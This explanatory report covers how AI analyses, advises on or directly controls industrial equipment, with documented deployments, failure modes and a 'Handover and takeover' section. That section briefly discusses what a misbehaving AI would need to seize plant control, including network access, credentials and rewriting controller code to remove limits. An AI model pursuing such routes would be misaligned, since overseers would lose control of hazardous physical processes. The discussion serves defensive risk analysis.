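# AI in Machinery, Infrastructure and Manufacturing: Risks and Obstacles to Takeover

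## How is AI connected to machinery, and how much does it control today?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers, furnaces and production lines. Most of it uses no machine learning. A sensor takes a reading, and a small computer compares it with a target and adjusts a valve or motor. Over the past decade engineers have added AI, mostly to analyse plant data and advise staff, but at a few sites to operate equipment directly. In the best-documented cases of direct control, the AI has a narrow task, such as adjusting two valves on a chemical column or running a data centre's cooling. It works within limits set by engineers, and an operator can switch it off.

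How much an AI system can do to a machine depends on where its output enters the control system and whether a person has to approve that output first.

### A control loop, step by step

The operators of a small town's water tank might want the water to stand at 3 metres. This target is called the setpoint. A sensor at the bottom of the tank measures the water pressure, which is about 29 kilopascals at a depth of 3 metres, and sends the reading down a wire as an electric current. The wire runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs, in that order, many times a second.

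Suppose the level has dropped to 2.8 metres. The program subtracts the reading from the setpoint and gets an error *e* of 0.2 metres. It then works out how far to open the inlet valve, commonly with a formula that engineers call PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

valve opening = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (*e* summed over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

An engineer tunes the three constants. The first term responds to the present error, the second removes a shortfall that persists, and the third damps overshoot. If K₁ is 50 percentage points per metre, an error of 0.2 metres adds 10 percentage points to the valve opening. The motor that turns the valve is the actuator, which converts a command into physical action. Water flows in, the next reading shows a smaller error, and the valve begins to close. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action affects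 the next measurement.

An operator follows all this on a screen called a human-machine interface. The screen is part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant or network. Large process plants use a similar system called a distributed control system (DCS). From the screen, the operator can change the setpoint, or switch the valve to manual and position it by hand. If the screen fails, the PLC keeps the level at 3 metres. A careful designer also fits a float switch near the rim that stops the pump regardless of what the PLC commands. Hazardous plants have more elaborate protections of this kind, called safety instrumented systems.

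PID control works well for one measurement and one valve. When many valves affect one another, plants add advanced process control (APC), which coordinates them using a mathematical model of the process. Neither method can handle some tasks, so experienced operators still adjust the valves by hand. Some of the most closely documented AI control began with a task of this kind.

### Where AI sits in a plant

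Engineers describe the layers of an industrial site with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0, the equipment itself, to level 5, the corporate network. The tank's sensor and valve are at level 0, its PLC at level 1 and the operator's screen at level 2. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries sorted established and potential uses of industrial AI by these levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table below condenses theirs.

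| Purdue level | What sits there | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models or reveal large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
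| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate IT | AI agents and language models for workflow; joint analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. So the AI closest to the physical equipment is usually a small numerical model built for one job, while the general-purpose systems that can write code and carry out long plans tend to be furthest away. This gap matters when assessing whether a capable AI could seize machinery, but vendors are now narrowing it, as the engineering tools described below show.

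Very little in the table involves AI giving commands. Balancing loads and maintaining a safe state come closest. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. Their advice is voluntary, and some plants had given AI more control than it recommends years before it appeared.

### A ladder of authority

The water tank gives a way to rank what an AI system may do:

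1. It analyses data. A model studies the tank's readings and warns of a likely leak.
2. It advises. The model recommends filling the tank to 3.4 metres overnight, when power is cheap, and an operator types in the new setpoint or ignores the advice.
3. It changes setpoints within limits. The model enters 3.4 metres itself, and the PLC accepts any value between 2.5 and 3.5.
4. It commands actuators. The model sends the valve opening directly, in place of the PID formula.
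5. It rewrites the control program. The model edits the PLC's code, which may include the lines that hold the limits of 2.5 and 3.5.

Analysis and advice are both forms of advisory mode, in which a person acts on the AI's output. In closed-loop control, the output goes straight to the equipment. Even at the highest level, an AI that drafts new controller code for an engineer to approve is still advising, although controller code is more consequential than a setpoint.

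At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell software monitors a delayed coking unit, which cracks heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. The software does not control the equipment, and operators decide how to respond to its warnings. *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, in BIC Magazine, reports that it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell's Russ Ford gives a warning time of "up to 10 minutes" in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026), which is inconsistent with an average of 12 unless the two figures cover different periods. Five events are also too few to establish how accurate the forecasts are. Power grids have similar tools. CISA and its partners mention models built into vendors' devices that predict how grid frequency will behave.

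**Advice.** Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, announced in November 2026 that AI models were recommending operating conditions at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. The models combine equations for the chemistry with machine learning on more than a million simulations the company ran in advance, so they produce an answer in seconds. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard with the recommendations in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the saving. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. Evonik is developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically, which would take the models beyond giving advice.

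Google moved from advisory to closed-loop control of its data centre cooling in 2018. Two years earlier, it had built a system that recommended changes to the cooling, which staff had to approve and carry out. The same staff found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

**Setpoints within limits.** Google's later system fits best here because a local control system stands between the AI and the cooling equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes, readings from thousands of sensors go to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The AI discards low-confidence actions, checks the rest against safety constraints defined by the operators, and sends the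 selected actions to the data centre. The local control system checks these instructions against a second set of constraints before carrying them out. Operators can switch from AI mode to conventional rules at any time. If the AI breaches a constraint, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state.

Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings for reliability. The direct system saved about 30% on average after nine months, up from 12% at launch. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings under the earlier advisory system at around 40%, though the two figures may rest on different baselines.

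**Commanding actuators.** The best-documented case is a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant, formerly owned by JSR, now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. The automation company Yokogawa replaced those adjustments with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually learns a policy that earns more reward. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm in 2018. It needs relatively few trials to reach a robust policy, according to the announcement of the first test (Yokogawa 2022).

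The trials took place in a simulator the engineers had built from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that engineers then reviewed the model's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they found its actions hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The model took control of the column only after this, and from 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

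ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Over that time, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam and carbon dioxide compared with manual control, but this figure covers only the steam used to maintain this one liquid level, not the whole plant. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years without problems that ENEOS traced to the model. All these results come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 coverage, but four years of routine production is still much stronger evidence than a pilot.

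The AI at Yokkaichi works within rule-based limits. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The DCS alarms and interlocks (automatic rules that block or stop an unsafe action) remain active, and operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control.

Aramco has applied the same algorithm to a larger task. At its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with an amine solvent. In preliminary results, they cut amine and steam use by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. The agents work through the plant's existing control system, and the engineers left its interlocks intact. Operators still intervene by hand, though much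 less often. The system was still under detailed evaluation at the time of Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

According to Ford, an AI agent in a Honeywell pilot at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. This is harder than adjusting a steady process, because abnormal situations are rarer and vary more. Ford does not specify which equipment the agent could move or within what limits, so its authority is difficult to compare with that of the Yokkaichi system. In January, WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) listed estimates of potential gains, such as up to 20% more efficiency. Ten months later, according to WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), Borouge was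 still calling the project a proof of concept.

In November 2026, Rockwell Automation, a large maker of programmable logic controllers, previewed FactoryTalk Conductor, a platform that coordinates AI agents that prepare changes to controller programs and test them on simulated equipment. Engineers review each change before it reaches production, according to iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas*. Rockwell expects to start selling the platform in early 2027. The AI is advisory because engineers approve its output. However, the changes it proposes are to the code that every later command has to pass through, and the protection from human review depends on how closely an engineer reads what the agents wrote.

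These cases also differ in speed. Google's AI acts every five minutes, and the Yokkaichi model took over a job that operators had done every 15 minutes. A cloud service or a large model can keep up with that pace, but it could not easily replace a controller that must respond within milliseconds. CISA and its partners warn that AI may miss the strict timing that such control requires. Manufacturers are working on this by running models closer to the machine. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* describes how AI models on a factory computer can now send output to Siemens's S7 controllers in real time, for uses such as motion control.

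### How much industrial AI only advises?

There appears to be no sound survey of what share of AI systems close a control loop. The nearest figure comes from Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, which surveyed more than 140 manufacturers about the AI they use. The figures were 42% for machine learning, 40% for generative and agentic AI, and 18% for "physical AI / closed-loop systems". The last category mixes robots with process control. It also counts companies rather than AI systems, so a firm with one AI-guided robot and forty advisory models would appear in the 18%. The share of AI systems that close a loop is probably lower, but the survey does not measure this.

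Press accounts of Rockwell's survey of more than 1,500 manufacturers differ on what its 34% figure measures. Automation World's *Digital Transformation is Considered Essential by Most Manufacturers, Report Finds* gives it as the share of manufacturers that AI "augments", while iProUP gives it as the share of operations that include AI. Neither account distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that controls machinery.

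*Global Autonomous Adoption* (Soyka, 2026) reports a study for Schneider Electric in which 400 executives and plant managers in energy and chemicals rated their own organisations at an average of 3.52 on a five-level scale that ends in full autonomy. That suggests far more autonomy than one would expect from deployments that cover one column or one gas-treatment unit at a time. The deployments are the better guide, because Schneider sells automation and executives may well count decades of ordinary automatic control as autonomy.

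One survey distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that acts alone, but only for security software. In Honeywell's 2026 benchmark, which Trend's *Honeywell* summarises, 72% of respondents cited AI-enabled threat detection in OT and 23% reported autonomous or agentic operation for that task. The use of AI to watch a network for intruders is weak evidence of how AI is used to open valves. Overall, the evidence supports a loose judgement that most industrial AI advises people, and that closed-loop AI exists and is commercially useful but uncommon.

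### Handover and takeover

The closed-loop deployments above are handovers, in which people chose to let AI run all or part of a physical process. At Google and Yokkaichi, they also kept the means to reverse that choice. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems would gain decisive control over resources or institutions against people's will. Either a handover or a takeover could put software in charge of a power station, but the obstacles to each are different.

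The obstacles to giving AI more control are people's reasons for withholding it. Deloitte's respondents most often named high costs (43%), followed by a lack of expertise and resistance to change (35% each). CISA and its partners say that AI may not meet the rigorous safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that auditors may be unable to trace its decisions. Ford expects that AI will soon be able to do more than some organisations will allow, so that operators' trust will limit its use more than its abilities do. A cheaper product, a revised standard or a good record over several years can overcome these obstacles. The same obstacles would do little to restrain an AI acting against its owners' wishes, because it would act without seeking certification or the operators' trust.

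Such an AI would need a network path to the controllers and credentials that they accept. Its commands would also have to get past local limits and physical interlocks, and past staff who can switch equipment to manual. CISA and its partners recommend an arrangement that restricts the AI's access. The plant pushes data out to the AI, through a one-way link where possible, and gives it no standing access inward.

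An advisory model can work behind a one-way link that only carries data out of the plant, but a closed-loop model in the cloud has to send commands back in. Google's design relies on constant communication between the cloud and the plant. Handing control to the AI for ordinary business reasons can therefore remove a barrier that would also have hindered a takeover. How much this matters depends on what the AI can control in the plant and which safeguards it cannot change. An attacker or a misbehaving model that captured the AI at Yokkaichi would control two valves, within fixed limits, until an operator switched it off. If the same AI could also rewrite the control program, it could remove any limits stored there, and only safeguards beyond its reach would still work.

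## Why does the same AI mistake cost more when it reaches a machine?

If an AI system misjudges a pressure in advisory mode, an operator can ignore its bad recommendation, but in closed-loop control the same mistake moves a valve. The harm then depends less on the AI than on the equipment. Some damage is permanent, some processes go from normal to dangerous in seconds, and in some plants trouble in one part spreads to the rest before anyone can isolate it. A company that installs one model at many sites also risks every site making the same mistake on the same day.

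### Harm that cannot be undone

Any wrong command to hazardous equipment may do permanent harm, while programmers can undo many errors by restoring an earlier version of a file. If a controller overfills a tank of acid, closing the valve stops the flow but doesn't undo the spill, which has already reached the ground and possibly people. Digital errors can be permanent too, since nobody can recall leaked medical records.

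Even repairable damage can take far longer to fix than to cause. On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds. Engineers needed 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that an expert panel blamed several factors, including the system's inability to control excess voltage. The collapse was a failure of grid control, not of AI, but an AI error with the same effect would take as long to repair.

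This limits how much an AI system can learn from its mistakes on real equipment. The engineers at Yokkaichi therefore let their algorithm make its early errors in a simulator. Errors there are harmless, but the algorithm can learn from them only in situations the simulator reproduces well.

### How long do people have to intervene?

People can recover from an error only if they finish responding before the process does harm:

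time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a tank has 100 cubic metres of spare volume, and an AI error makes inflow exceed outflow by 2 cubic metres a minute. The tank will overflow after 50 minutes. If an alarm sounds after 20 minutes, the operator takes 5 minutes to confirm the problem and a colleague takes 10 to reach the valve and close it, the valve is shut 15 minutes before the tank would overflow. If the alarm fails and the next inspection is an hour after the error begins, the tank overflows before anyone checks it.

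AI can change both sides of this inequality. A model that spots trouble early shortens detection time, which is the purpose of the warning software at Port Arthur. A model that saves money by keeping the tank fuller cuts the time until harm. With only 20 cubic metres of spare capacity, the tank overflows after 10 minutes, so the 35-minute response that was adequate before is now too slow. Nothing has malfunctioned yet, so the plant's records would show only the saving. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

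People may have only seconds to respond to a failure on a power grid. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Devices called protective relays monitor the current and voltage on each line and open its circuit breakers when they detect a fault, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second. When one line disconnects, its power shifts to others, which may then overload and disconnect in turn. Only automatic equipment is fast enough to stop such a cascade. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that people cannot stop one once it has started.

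### The 2003 blackout

The blackout that the task force investigated involved no AI. It began in Ohio, where ordinary alarm software failed at a utility called FirstEnergy. It affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

The alarms stopped working at about 14:14, but the operators' screens did not show the failure. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its rated load, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Staff at a neighbouring utility, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy itself phoned the control room with clues. The operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, and dismissed the clues or failed to connect them. Computer staff had restarted a failed server at 15:08 and believed they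 had fixed the problem. They first heard about the missing alarms at 15:42.

At 16:05:57 a fourth major line disconnected, and after that it was too late to prevent the cascade. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

People therefore had an hour between the first line failure and the point after which the blackout could not be stopped, but they did not use it because they did not know they needed to act. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. The blackout eventually affected 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting off demand and did not try to do it by hand.

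An AI monitor that stopped working without notice would put operators in the same position. They would read its silence as good news.

### When switching off is not safe

People's first instinct with a misbehaving machine is to turn it off, and for a factory press this usually works. Once the press has stopped and a brake holds the heavy ram in place, it can stand idle for a week and only production is lost. A safe state is a condition in which equipment can be left without causing harm, and for a press that is close to being without power.

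An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, so a person or a control system has to keep flying it until it lands. A glass furnace holds molten material that solidifies if the heat is off for long, which can wreck the furnace. To shut down safely, the furnace has to be cooled or drained in controlled stages.

A grid is even harder to stop safely, because switching off parts of it can spread a blackout. In 2003, the relay on the fourth line treated a heavy load at low voltage as a distant short circuit and disconnected the line. It worked as designed, as did many of the relays that tripped after it, each protecting its own equipment but shifting load onto other lines. Cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand would also have meant switching something off. The effect depended on which part went off, how much and when, and an emergency stop button has no way to select these.

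Operators can sometimes switch off the AI and let conventional controls keep the process running, as at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres. This is much safer than stopping the equipment, but it works only if the older controls still function and staff still know how to use them. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Handing control to AI becomes difficult to reverse if a plant removes its old controls to save money or loses the last people who could run it by hand.

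### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, with little slack and steps that follow one another quickly, so a fault in one part soon forces changes in the next. Perrow placed chemical plants and nuclear power stations in this group, but considered most manufacturing simpler, with more slack.

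Perrow argued that people on the spot in such systems must be free to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but that tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires strict, rehearsed responses under central control. He doubted that one organisation could do both. Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Engineers had installed a backup server at FirstEnergy in case the main one failed, but the same fault affected both. When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program moved automatically to the backup, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, the operators' screens, which normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds, took up to 59 seconds to refresh.

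Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to contradict his theory. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants do dangerous, fast-moving work with few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of small errors, and authority that, in an emergency, passes to whoever knows most. On a carrier deck, a junior sailor who spots a hazard can halt landings. If the Berkeley group is right, an organisation can combine strict routine with local judgement after all.

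Defenders of Perrow reply that a good safety record may be partly luck. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of the United States' nuclear forces, described a string of close calls even though there had never been an accidental detonation. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because any number of safe years is compatible with an accident that has not happened yet.

The 2003 blackout provides some evidence for both sides. The North American Electric Reliability Council, which set the industry's rules, took the optimistic view. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), it refused to count the alarm failure or the trees as causes and blamed preventable decisions by people and organisations. Better tree cutting alone might have kept the lines in service. The software fault is better evidence for Perrow. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes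 had gained write access to the same data at once, which could happen only within a window of milliseconds. The software had run for more than three million hours without exposing the fault, and engineers took about eight weeks to find it. Mike Unum, who worked for the manufacturer, doubted that more testing would have caught it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because good organisations can make accidents rarer even if, as Perrow claims, the number will not fall to zero. Adding AI can worsen both of the conditions Perrow blames, complexity and tight coupling. CISA and its partners list added complexity among AI's risks, along with cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions". The remedies the Berkeley researchers found also depend on experienced people, whom a highly automated plant may no longer employ.

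### One model in a thousand plants

If 1,000 plants each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a wrongful shutdown caused by their AI, there will be one such shutdown a year on average. The average is the same whether the faults are independent or the plants all run one model with a shared fault, but a shared fault could shut down many plants at once.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
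| Average shutdowns per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no shutdowns | about 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 stop together | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

When one plant stops, its customers can buy elsewhere and the vendor can send its best engineers, but when all 1,000 stop, customers have no working plant to buy from and each plant has to wait its turn for help. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a model.

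The shared fault is also harder to notice in advance. It causes no shutdowns in 999 years out of 1,000, so the plants that share it look more reliable than the independent plants, which have scattered shutdowns. Several years without an incident are therefore weak evidence that a widely used model has no such fault.

Real systems fall between the two columns. If 5% of the shutdown risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is local, the chance that all the plants stop together is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year. Using ten independently built models, each in 100 plants, would limit any one fault to 100 plants, but the chance that at least one group stops would rise to about 1 in 100.

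A shared flaw also needs a shared trigger to cause failures at many sites at once. More than 100 utilities used FirstEnergy's alarm software, but the fault had appeared nowhere else because it depended on a rare sequence of local events. This gave the manufacturer time to send every customer a correction. Similarly, once engineers understand a fault in a shared AI model, they can remove it everywhere the model is used.

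### Failures that hit many machines at once

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update with a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon tried to read a 21st input value when it had received only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

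CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Many needed a technician to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. An ordinary programming error caused the failure, although CrowdStrike advertises its use of AI to detect attacks. The failure is still a useful example for AI in machinery because vendors can distribute a new AI model in the same way.

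On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's AI-driven taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

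The backlog grew because requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Suppose that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the blackout produces 40. After half an hour, 600 requests, including any repeats, are waiting, and a new one will take another 30 minutes to reach the front. A confirmation step that is sensible and takes little time when one car needs help fails when hundreds need help at once for the same reason.

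During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials, and workers had to move over 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably counts stops, since Waymo had only about 800 to 1,000 cars in the city. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company.

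The AI handled most of the dark traffic signals, and the bottleneck was the human help it relied on. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises the idea that a car has reached an acceptable fallback condition when it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, and suggested that this is hard to untangle if the system treats each car as independent.

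Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a blackout, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking for help. This removes the queue, but a wrong instruction could reach every car at once.

A similar failure followed in China on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some on an expressway. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), there were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a communications or software fault had triggered a "safe stop" in many cars, and that the design may not have allowed for so many stopping at once. The cars used AI, but these early reports do not establish that it caused the failure.

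Waymo's problems later in 2026 show more clearly one driving system making the same mistake in different places. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove onto flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). That month it also paused service in five cities where its cars had trouble avoiding floods, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. In November, heavy rain stranded several of its cars in San Francisco.

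Also in November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and that Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every city that had them. Waymo said its recent construction-zone encounters had involved no collisions or injuries. A regulator who distrusts one copy of a driving system has reason to distrust them all, so even a harmless error can take a whole fleet out of use. If a city came to depend on that fleet, suspending it as a precaution would seriously disrupt the city.

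### Compared with human operators

None of this shows that AI control is more dangerous than human control. In 2003, people let trees grow into power lines and ignored the phone calls. The AI's record at Yokkaichi is good evidence that it controls the column reliably, but accidents are too rare for one column's record to show whether AI control reduces them.

Road traffic provides more data. According to GSMinfo, Waymo maintains that its cars have fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries. This alone does not show that the cars are safer, because most minor collisions between human drivers cause no injuries either. A fair comparison needs crashes per mile on similar roads in similar weather, because Waymo withdraws its cars from floods and,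 for now, from freeways, where people still drive. Crash rates also leave out harm such as the delayed ambulance.

A shared AI model can do less harm than human operators if it makes fewer mistakes, even when each mistake stops all thousand plants at once. Suppose human operators would wrongly shut down each plant twice a year, at different times, while the AI would wrongly shut down all of them together once a year on average. If 1,000 simultaneous shutdowns do as much harm as 1,000 separate ones, the AI halves the harm. It does more harm than the operators only if stopping all the plants together is more than twice as harmful as stopping them one at a time. That may never be true for factories with full warehouses, but it almost certainly would be for power stations on one grid, because the others can cover for one station that stops, but none would be left to cover if they all stopped.

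## How does AI fail when it monitors or runs an industrial process?

An industrial AI may act on a false reading, rely on an outdated model of the plant or pursue a target that leaves out something important. Operators may then miss the error because they trust the system. CISA and its partners list ten risks of AI in operational technology, including poor data, model drift, decisions that are hard to explain and overreliance by staff. They say the list is incomplete, and it has no separate entry for badly specified targets or for AI agents that work against each other.

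### Faulty sensors

In 2026 the Swedish research institute RISE tested whether AI agents could look after a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill. The agents monitored the drying, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. During the test, a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. According to etn.se, a Swedish electronics news site, none of the AI models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged wood, and no alarm sounded.

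etn.se names neither the models nor the number of runs, so the result can't show how often agents miss such a fault or whether a stronger model would have found it. But some sensor faults are hard for any model to find, as a simplified kiln shows.

A kiln dries timber by heating it and venting damp air. If the air becomes too dry, the surface of a board shrinks faster than its core and the wood cracks. Suppose a controller holds the humidity at 60%, but the sensor develops an error that raises its reading by half a percentage point a day. Each day the controller vents a little more air to bring the reading back to 60%. After 20 days the screen still shows 60%, but the true humidity is 50%. An alarm set to sound outside 55–65% doesn't go off, because the controller keeps the sensor's reading at 60%.

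The reading is the sum of two unknowns:

reading = true humidity + sensor error

If a sensor reads 60, the true humidity could be 60, or it could be 50 with the sensor off by 10. An AI that receives only this reading can't tell which is true, however capable it is. Joakim Eriksson, who built RISE's simulator, says an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. The AI needs a second measurement that depends on the true humidity, such as the position of the vents or the weight of the wood. A good model could then notice that the vents were opening wider every day for no apparent reason.

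People make this mistake too. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a faulty gauge showed the liquid level in a distillation tower slowly falling while the tower was overfilling. The explosion that followed killed 15 people. Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have exposed the error, but the control system displayed the two on separate screens.

RISE is working on ways to label each measurement with what the sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may signal a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of the OTTO project, which will run until April 2029 and test its methods in pilot plants, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026). Such labels should help an AI reject absurd values, but they would not reveal a sensor stuck at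 a false but plausible reading of 60%.

### Model drift

An AI can fail even when its sensors are accurate if the process has changed since it was trained. Suppose one tonne of steam an hour warms a liquid by 10°C when a heat exchanger is clean, but only by 8°C once scale has built up. A model trained on the clean exchanger will supply four tonnes an hour to heat the liquid by 40°C, but the liquid will warm by only 32°C. A simple temperature controller would keep increasing the steam until the liquid was hot enough. A model that plans production hours ahead, or estimates a quality that no instrument measures directly, gets no such immediate correction.

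Drift does not always ruin a model quickly, as the long record at Yokkaichi shows. But it can be hard to tell drift from a faulty sensor, because in both cases the model's predictions stop matching the readings. Retraining is the right fix if the process has changed, but if the sensor is wrong, it teaches the model to treat false readings as normal. CISA and its partners advise owners to update and validate their models regularly, but a plant that does so without first checking its instruments could make its model worse.

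### False alarms

A more sensitive monitor would catch more of these faults but also raise more false alarms. Suppose an AI checks each of 50 pumps every ten minutes and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks. Operators will get 72 false alarms a day. If one of the pumps fails every ten days, there will be about 720 false alarms for each true one, and most people would stop investigating long before the true one came.

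Even genuine alarms can overwhelm people. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. CISA and its partners warn that errors in AI alarms could add to operators' workload, distract them and cause needless shutdowns.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several abnormal readings in a row. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models as operators of a simulated chemical plant. Its fault detector uses limits that normal operation exceeds about 1% of the time, and it confirms a fault only after three consecutive readings above a limit. If readings were independent, three consecutive readings during normal operation would all exceed a limit about once in a million times. In a real plant, each reading resembles the one before it, so false alarms would be more common. Waiting also leaves less time to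 intervene.

### Invented facts and hidden instructions

Language models have some problems that small numerical models do not. They generate text that is likely to follow from what came before, so they can produce a plausible figure when they lack the true one. An operator who asks for a vessel's pressure limit might get the limit of a similar vessel, worded as confidently as a correct answer. For this reason, CISA and its partners concluded in December 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Models have improved a great deal since, but the 2026 tests described below give little reason to withdraw the advice.

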